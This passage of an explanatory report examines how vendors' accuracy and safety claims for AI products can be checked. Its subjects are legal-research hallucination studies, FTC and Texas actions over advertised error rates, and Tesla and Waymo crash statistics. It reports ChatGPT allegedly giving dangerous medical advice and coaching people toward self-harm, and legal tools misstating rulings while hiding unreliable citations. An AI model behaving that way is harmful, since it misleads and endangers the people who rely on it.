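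Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Longer answers have more room for error, which the researchers suggest is one reason for Westlaw's higher rate, but length can explain only part of the gap. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word and Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, about 31% of its full answers would have contained an error, compared with 44% of Westlaw's.

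Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool described one Supreme Court ruling as the opposite of what it was. It also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented an old rule on searching cars as current law and cited the case that overturned it. Westlaw's tool also repeatedly drew statements from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was leaving out citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law, which would make the statements most likely to be false the hardest to check.

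Lawyers can catch most such errors by reading the cited cases and checking that they still apply. They can do this more easily than most users of AI can check its answers, because they can search the legal sources themselves. But checking every statement takes much of the time the tool is meant to save.

### Access and the vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access, so the researchers tested its Ask Practical Law AI instead. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported a company spokesperson's objection that this tool was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's was. Bob Ambrogi, who had conducted the interview with Dahn, pointed out in LawNext (2024) that the "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool. Both objections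 were fair, but the researchers could not have tested Westlaw's tool without the company's cooperation.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool. They ran their questions on it in late May and published the results in June. They also rechecked every answer they had marked as a hallucination, which barely changed the figures.

Dahn replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company had found the tool about 90% accurate on hundreds of real-world questions. He said two lawyers had graded each answer and a more senior one had settled disagreements. He also suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask, and said the tool's homepage had always warned of occasional inaccuracies. The post included neither the test questions nor the criteria for an accurate answer.

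The treatment of incomplete answers can explain only part of the gap between 90% and 42%. If every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, Westlaw's tool would have scored 67% on the Stanford questions. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of questions or from how strictly the graders treated small errors in long answers.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they made their questions challenging, and that their figures do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Only the vendors know what customers ask. The researchers were testing the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved hallucinations, and hard questions are a fair way to do that.

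LexisNexis's terms of service also limited the test. They prohibit customers from using a program to send questions, so the researchers had to paste each one into a chat window, which is one reason they asked 202 questions and not thousands. Some software licences go further and forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. Database companies have used such terms, known as DeWitt clauses, since the 1980s.

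A law firm that subscribes to one of these tools can still test it on a small scale. It could take 30 questions that its lawyers have already researched and compare the tool's answers with theirs. A tool that errs 10% of the time would get about 3 wrong, and one that errs 33% of the time about 10, so the test would usually show whether the vendor's figure or Stanford's is closer to the truth for that firm's work, though 30 questions are too few to confirm an error rate of "nearly zero".

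The Stanford figures date from spring 2024, and the products have changed since. LexisNexis released its second version within weeks of the test, and the researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the test. Current tools may be much better, but LLRX (2026), an online publication on legal research, reviewed the Stanford results in April 2026 and reported no newer test. Magesh and colleagues noted in 2025 that no trusted body tests legal AI the way the US standards agency NIST tests facial recognition.

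The researchers have published half of their questions and withheld the rest, so that later tools can be tested on questions the models have not seen in training. However, the vendors received all the questions when the researchers typed them into the tools.

### One severe error in 100,000

Customers had a much harder time checking the claims of Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' care from their medical records. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same rate. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces had announced that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries.

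The advertised rate doesn't specify a unit, such as summaries or sentences. If it counts summaries, then by the rule of three, someone would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to support it. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. If it counts sentences, and a summary has 20, then 15,000 summaries with no severe errors would be enough, but up to 1 summary in 5,000 could still contain one. The rate also depends on who decides which errors are severe.

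The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have broken the state's consumer protection law. Pieces settled in 2024 by signing an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state. The company must either clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Pieces can therefore comply by publishing a definition, without anyone outside the company checking the number.

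Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate. Healthcare Dive reported that the company also stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years and did not resolve the dispute over the true rate.

### An accuracy of 98.3%, on a different kind of text

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could trace an advertised accuracy figure to its source in its case against Workado, an Arizona company that formerly traded as Content at Scale AI. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. From September 2023, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

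According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or train the model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from tests on academic text. They also published tests on other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing, so its customers needed the results for non-academic text.

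The FTC described the tool as barely better than a coin toss for customers who wanted to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy. That is fair for those customers but not for the tool as a whole, because a coin toss would also flag about half of the human-written texts. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% accuracy on AI texts come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones.

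Unlike the hospitals that used Pieces, Workado's customers could have checked its claim in an afternoon. They could have tested the tool on 40 texts of known origin, half of them written by an AI. A tool that is 98.3% accurate would make about one mistake, and one that is 74.5% accurate would make about ten.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. Under the *Decision and Order*, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. It must keep its test data and records showing how it avoided overlap with the training data and why the test data suited the product's expected use. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement.

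Customers may not see that evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the proposed order would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such requirement, although its definitions still refer to a provision on a "public statement" about evidence. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, replying that the order already addressed the problem.

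### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's advertising rule, which goes back to a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An objective claim is one that evidence could show to be true or false, such as "98.3% accurate". Workado's claim that its checker was "one of the most trusted" is much vaguer. A company breaks the rule if it had no adequate evidence when it published the claim, even if later tests prove the claim right. The FTC can therefore demand the vendor's evidence and check whether it matches the advertisement, without measuring the product's accuracy itself.

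How much evidence a company needs to support a claim depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and on what experts in the field would expect. The standards for AI are still developing and will probably require information about how the vendor trained and tested the model, according to the law firm Crowell's commentary *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025).

The FTC also judges an advertisement by what reasonable customers would take it to mean. A vendor that promises "hallucination-free" citations may therefore have trouble defending that claim with a narrow definition that customers never saw. Magesh and colleagues warned legal vendors of this risk. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

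The rule may deter vendors from inventing figures, but enforcement comes late. Workado advertised its accuracy from at least November 2022 until June 2024. The final order came 14 months later, long after people might have relied on the tool to judge students' essays, and gave the company another 180 days to notify its customers.

The rule also does little to help users judge a tool on their own task. If Workado had advertised 98.3% accuracy "on research abstracts", the students' tests would have supported the claim, but a marketer would still not have known how well the tool worked on marketing copy. Strict enforcement can also lead vendors to disclose less, because a vendor that publishes no figures has nothing to substantiate. Rulings on Tesla's marketing, discussed with its crash statistics, concern a product's name more than any figure.

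### Suits over statements about safety

Safety claims are harder to check against evidence because they usually have no number or test attached. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia, and coaching people to kill themselves or others (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026).

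The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists further demands, including damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. One proposed order would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect, that the company had introduced protections for different age groups, and that it would keep improving safeguards such as parental controls. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) still described them as allegations on 4 December in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

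The states may be able to win by showing that OpenAI knew of a serious risk and left it out of its public statements, without showing how often ChatGPT harms people. A parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT would care more about the rate of harm, which OpenAI is best placed to calculate.

The FTC is also investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have harmed consumers. A spokesperson confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, after it had reportedly been under way for months (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It covers unfair and deceptive practices, which can include misleading the public about a product's capabilities (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*).

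In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC can use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Customers cannot make that comparison because they see only the marketing and whatever incidents the companies disclose. Neither company commented when news of the inquiry broke, and at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

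## Tesla's Full Self-Driving: crash statistics the vendor controls

Unlike the vendors of legal research tools, Tesla publishes both a crash statistic and the method behind it. Outsiders can check the reasoning but not the crash records, which Tesla keeps. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is software that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways and city streets. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when it goes wrong. Tesla designed its older and simpler system, Autopilot, only for highways.

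In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer and that this would drive sales. The board chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure at a shareholder meeting that November. At the same meeting, chief executive Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes and said Tesla was almost comfortable letting drivers text at the wheel. The 85% comes from a revised calculation in which cars using FSD travel about seven times as far between crashes as the average US vehicle, which is equivalent to about 86% fewer crashes per mile.

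Reuters examined these claims in May 2026 and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten of them said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

### How ten becomes three

The largest error concerns what counts as a crash. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which airbags deployed. For the US average, it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag, so the US total included crashes that Tesla left out of its own. Tesla also counts every vehicle in those crashes toward the US total, including a car with only a dented bumper if another car was towed.

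Tesla says it chose the tow-away database because the alternatives were a worse match. One covers crashes reported to the police, about 72% of which damage only property, and another covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also points out that many crashes go unreported, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries, which makes the average driver look safer than they are. These points are fair, but the tow-away database also records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have compared only crashes in which they did.

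Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former statistician at the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did that calculation for Reuters. When both sides of the comparison counted only airbag crashes, the advantage fell from ten times to about three. Two other researchers checked the result and agreed.

Tesla's November 2025 revision removed Autopilot's miles but still compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If the same correction applies, the new figure falls from seven times to a little over two.

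### Why three is not the answer either

Benedetti told Reuters that the corrected figure does not mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because the comparison has other flaws. One is that Teslas in the US are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles. Almost every manufacturer has added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years, so a new car of any make should be safer than average.

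Safety features do not explain the whole gap, because Tesla's figures also show better than average results for its oldest cars, built before it added those features. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, reports in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that these cars travelled 776,000 miles between major crashes off the highway, compared with 505,000 for the average US vehicle. FSD cannot be the reason they went about 50% farther between crashes. The reason may be who buys Teslas, where they drive them, or crashes missing from Tesla's data.

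A better comparison is with newer Teslas driven by hand. Koopman notes that Tesla's figures give 8.9 million miles between major crashes with FSD and 5 million without it, a ratio of about 1.8.

Road type also affects the comparison. Tesla estimates that the average US vehicle has about three times as many major crashes per mile off the highway as on it. In North America in 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles people drove by hand in newer Teslas, according to *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence Tesla prepared for European regulators. That difference alone would make FSD look about 1.2 times safer, even if it and the human drivers drove equally well. A system used only on highways, as Autopilot is meant to be, would look about twice as safe. The "ten times" claim included Autopilot's miles.

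Tesla now reports crash figures for highways and other roads separately, which removes much of this problem. But the federal databases have no matching breakdown, so Tesla estimates the US average for each type of road from the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars.

Even on the same type of road, drivers choose when to switch the system on. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly switches itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Any crashes that follow count against human driving. Tesla acknowledges on its dashboard that its fleet statistics do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and should not be read as estimates of FSD's causal effect.

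Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before it. If FSD drifts towards the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and the car hits a barrier eight seconds later, Tesla would count that as a crash in manual driving. This lowers FSD's total and raises the manual total it is compared with. NHTSA uses 30 seconds for its own reports, but that window also includes crashes unrelated to the system, such as one in a car park 25 seconds after the driver switched it off. Tesla could publish its rate under both windows, since it already has to identify US crashes within 30 seconds of FSD being on in order to report them.

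Some crashes never reach Tesla's database. The cars send crash data over a mobile connection, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it, so the missing crashes are likely to be among the worst. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data, and notes that in one lawsuit over a death Tesla denied having a crash report that the car had sent. Crashes of hand-driven Teslas can go missing in the same way, so the gaps distort the comparison with other makes more than the comparison between Teslas with FSD on and off.

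Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving by hand. That may be slightly too agnostic. Tesla's dashboard compares FSD with newer hand-driven Teslas on four types of road in North America, and FSD's reported advantage in major crashes ranges from about 1.7 times on local streets to 3.2 times on main through roads. Most known biases favour FSD, so its true advantage is probably smaller, but it is more likely than not to have one.

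### What the figure says about the system alone

Even a perfect comparison would measure the crash rate of FSD and a driver together, because the driver is supposed to correct the system's mistakes. A user who wants to stop watching the road needs the crash rate of FSD without a driver correcting it, which can be very different.

The figure of 8.9 million miles between major crashes with FSD on depends partly on how many crashes drivers prevent. For simplicity, we assume that a driver could in principle prevent any crash. If drivers prevent half of the crashes FSD would otherwise have, the system alone would crash about every 4.5 million miles, compared with every 5 million for newer Teslas driven by hand. If they prevent nine in ten, it would crash every 890,000 miles. FSD alone would do at least as well as a newer Tesla driven by hand only if drivers prevented no more than about 44% of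 its crashes.

Tesla has records of how often drivers intervene that would help to settle this. Former employees told Reuters that screens in a Utah office showed the miles between interventions, and one said the figure went up and down with no consistent improvement.

Tesla tested FSD on roundabouts 6,974 times in six European cities. It passed 98.9% of the tests, failing about one in 91, and Tesla counted none of the failures as safety-critical. Still, at that rate, a commuter who drives through four roundabouts a day would see a failure about once every 23 days and would have to notice it.

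Drivers may also pay less attention as the system improves. NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC that the taboo had faded as the system got better. By contrast, Tesla's dashboard shows that on highways, its cameras detected a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on as in manual driving. But some owners defeat the camera with sunglasses or a photograph of themselves in front of the lens, so the count may miss the least attentive drivers.

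A claim that a car is ten times safer can make drivers who believe it less attentive, but the crash rate behind the claim depends on drivers watching the road.

### Crash reports without miles

Outsiders have one source on Tesla crashes other than the company's marketing. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. For systems like FSD and Autopilot, manufacturers must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle was towed (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total.

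Readers can learn little about safety from that share alone. Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle site Electrek, believes Tesla owners also drive more miles with such systems than owners of any other make. NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can turn the 4,000 reports into a crash rate. Tesla does publish total miles for FSD, but the reports mix FSD with Autopilot.

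Tesla also asks NHTSA to treat three parts of its crash reports as confidential business information: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was approved for that road. It has blacked out the description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether a fault persisted after an update.

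In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allows this. They point out in their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether withheld information qualifies as confidential. The senators want manufacturers to report miles, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim.

According to the letter, NHTSA says the order provides early warning of defects and was never meant to support comparisons between companies. Counts can be enough for early warning. NHTSA is investigating dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and repeated failures of that kind point to a defect regardless of mileage. But early warning doesn't help a buyer check whether the "seven times safer" claim is true.

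No US agency has taken on that question. NHTSA referred Reuters to the FTC, which declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla as of May 2026. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive, but the ruling concerned the name, not the crash statistics.

### What journalists could work out

Tesla leaves some fields visible in its reports, including the city, month, vehicle, speed before the crash and time of the incident. Electrek uses them to identify fatal crashes that local news outlets had covered as ordinary accidents. Its journalists convert the time in a report to local time, compare it with the time the police gave, and check that the city, vehicle and outcome match.

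A match shows that a Tesla driver-assistance system was on during a particular fatal crash or shortly before it, which the public did not know. It doesn't show that the system caused the crash, because the description that might explain the cause is blacked out. Matched cases also can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because they include only fatal crashes that the press covered in enough detail, and the mileage data are still missing.

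Journalists who estimate the miles themselves can make Tesla's error in reverse. Tesla operates a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 reported crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. The "4x worse" comes from comparing this with Tesla's figure for an average driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) in a fraction of a second. Two of the robotaxi crashes were bumps into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph, so they would not count. The robotaxis may still be worse than human drivers, but this calculation doesn't establish by how much.

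### What Tesla gave European regulators

European regulators have to approve driver-assistance software before owners can use it, so they can demand evidence that US customers never see. In a November 2024 letter to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, Tesla linked to its safety report and wrote that more use of FSD leads to safer roads, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*, which drew on correspondence obtained through public records requests.

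RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. Soon afterwards, a Tesla manager sent Swedish officials a presentation claiming that FSD has seven times fewer crashes and could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. Researchers told Reuters that the lives and injuries totals assume a Tesla with FSD replaces every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

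The Swedish Transport Agency said it looks beyond headline figures. A Norwegian official told Tesla enthusiasts that the company had produced its figures itself and that they were hard to reconcile with official accident statistics. A Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" as showing a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data came from Tesla's safety report.

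RDW said it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs that RDW did itself over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. It compared cars that test drivers had driven with FSD in Europe against recent Teslas without FSD, which avoids comparing new cars with old ones.

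RDW's data included 1.8 million km of driving with FSD, which is far too little to measure a crash rate. According to figures Tesla released later, newer Teslas driven by hand in Europe crash about once every 2.1 million km, so those drivers would probably have had at most one crash over the same distance. The approval must therefore rest mainly on how the system behaved in tests and how well it monitors the driver.

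RDW found FSD at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, largely because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. It did not endorse the claim that FSD is seven times safer than human drivers, but it did say that proper use of driver assistance improves road safety. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a watchdog group, wrote to ministers that no public evidence supported that statement.

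The public cannot check RDW's work because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval. Popa reports that Tesla asked in 2024 for the assessment to be confidential. RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said in an interview quoted in Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." RDW's assurance deserves more weight than Tesla's advertising because RDW ran tests and does not sell cars.

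Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves, so all six approvals depend on one country's evidence.

RDW has also asked Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June, RDW announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with FSD "without any relevant incidents", but it didn't define "relevant". At the crash rate Tesla later reported for FSD in Europe, 24 million km would produce about three crashes, and the chance of having none would be only about 6%. It seems more likely that RDW left out crashes it did not blame on the system than that the Dutch drivers had none by luck.

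### Twelve crashes against 627

At the start of September 2026, ahead of a possible EU vote, Tesla published the dashboard it had sent to European regulators in April, along with a newer count of crashes among European customers. According to *FSD ile 4 kat daha az kaza*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, Tesla says everything on the dashboard predates April, so the newer count is separate from it.

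The new count covers 10 April to 24 August in the first five countries to approve FSD. Tesla reported 12 crashes with FSD on and 627 in newer Teslas driven by hand, and concluded that FSD had 4.1 times fewer crashes for the distance driven. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the distances, so anyone can recompute the rates.

| | Crashes with FSD | Distance with FSD (million km) | Crashes by hand | Distance by hand (million km) | Advantage of FSD |
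|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 | 65.5 | 137 | 578.1 | 5.2 times |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 | 490 | 717.6 | 2.8 times |
| All roads | 12 | 102.1 | 627 | 1,295.7 | 4.1 times |

The overall figure of 4.1 is too high because 64% of the distance driven with FSD was on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 45% of the distance driven by hand. At their own crash rates for each type of road, hand-driven Teslas would have had about 15.5 crashes over FSD's 65.5 million km on highways and about 25 over its 36.6 million km on other roads, or 40.5 in total. FSD had 12, an advantage of 3.4 times.

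Twelve crashes is also a small number. A system that averages between about 6 and 21 crashes over that distance could plausibly have had 12 by chance, so the advantage could be between 1.9 and 6.5 times. An earlier figure, from July, was 5.2 times over 65 million km.

Outsiders can also calculate how large the remaining biases would have to be to cancel FSD's advantage. If drivers used FSD only in easy conditions, those conditions would have to be 3.4 times safer than the ones they handled themselves on the same type of road. For the five-second window to explain the advantage, about 27 of the 627 crashes counted as hand-driven would need to have happened between 5 and 30 seconds after the driver or the car switched FSD off, and only Tesla can check how many did. Neither bias seems likely to explain the whole gap alone, but together they could explain a good part of it.

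Outsiders cannot check the figures of 12 and 627. Tesla says it spent several months auditing its earlier crash data with RDW, including which crashes Tesla attributed to FSD, but that data ended in October 2025. The new figures also don't show how many of the 12 crashes would have been worse, or how many more crashes would have happened, without a driver watching.

American results may not apply in Europe. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that European authorities test each update before Tesla can release it, and that the European version checks more closely whether the driver is paying attention. The European count should therefore be a better guide for European buyers than the American one, even though it is much smaller, at 12 crashes.

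### The EU vote

As of 5 December 2026, the EU had not voted on RDW's request for EU-wide approval under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation, which allows exemptions for new technologies that do not fit the existing rules. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The committee of national experts discussed the request in June without voting, and UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* reported that the October agenda listed only 25 minutes of further discussion. A vote is possible at the next meeting, on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

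Tesla has made concessions in the meantime. Germany's transport minister backed a fast approval in October, when Tesla offered to change the system's name (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Tesla has also cut the maximum by which drivers can set it to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. France, which had rejected the system in July, now plans to vote for it, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

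The Danish road authority says that if the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval and every national approval that relies on it would lapse after six months.

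## Waymo's robotaxis: crash records outsiders can recalculate

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, though its staff can advise a car remotely when it meets a confusing situation. Its crash rate therefore describes a system driving without a person on board ready to brake, unlike Tesla's, which describes Full Self-Driving together with a driver who corrects it. Waymo also publishes the data outsiders need to recalculate its rate.

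### What Waymo publishes

Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. The table gives the rate of crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
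| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Anyone can download the miles Waymo drove in each small area of a city, a list of its crashes, and the human crash figures it uses for comparison. The crash list includes the number of the report Waymo filed for each crash under the Standing General Order, the federal crash-reporting rule, so readers can look it up in the government's database. As of December 2025, no other operator was known to have released such data, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Waymo's own researchers.

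### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo's benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This weighting can make a large difference. Scanlon and colleagues report that when one driverless service in San Francisco opened commercially and moved into denser areas, the human crash rate where it drove was over 30% above the county's.

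Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68 to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. Without that correction, the human rate in the last row of the table would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury. If anything, leaving it out favours the human drivers.

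Both rates count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each driver, but it would look twice as bad if the human rate were the number of crashes divided by total miles.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

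In June, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have been over the 220 million miles to the end of March. By the end of June the reduction was 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 such crashes for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers.

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. A system that averages anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance could plausibly have had three, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right. Waymo's figure for airbag crashes is more precise. It implies about 80 crashes instead of 437, a reduction of 82%, with a plausible range of 77% to 85%.

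The number of serious crashes may also be too low, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports, which it has to request, and marks a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived. An earlier version of the page, with data to December 2025, also implies three serious crashes, so Waymo has since added about 100 million miles without adding a serious crash. At its earlier rate, that would happen by chance about one time in six, so either missing reports or chance could explain it.

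### What the insurers' institute found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers took all operators' federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private property and crashes in which a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. Operators had to report even light contact, so many of these were too minor for a human driver to report. The researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%.

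Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers on ordinary streets in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and about 3% higher in Austin. The Austin result rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9, so it is almost no evidence that Waymo is safer or less safe there. The mix of cities has little effect on the overall reduction. At each city's human rate, Waymo would have had about 192 crashes instead of 64, a reduction of 67%.

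The larger uncertainty is the researchers' judgement in excluding 308 other driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. They would have to be wrong about 128 of these for Waymo's crash rate to equal the human rate. Of the crashes they excluded as too minor across all operators, 16% had reports that mention police involvement. If 16% of Waymo's 308 should have counted, its rate would still be about 41% below the human rate.

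The two human rates for San Francisco are much further apart, with Waymo's at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably geographic, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive. Outsiders can test how much this matters by combining the figures least favourable to Waymo. Its cars' rate of 0.67 for all cities is still 55% below IIHS's human rate of 1.49. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in crashes involving its cars, but only police-reported injuries for human drivers.

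IIHS relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven, and two of the three researchers had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff. IIHS points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that other robotaxi companies do not release their mileage, so outsiders cannot tell how often their cars crash. Reading every crash report by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow.

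### Crash types and the companies' own accounts

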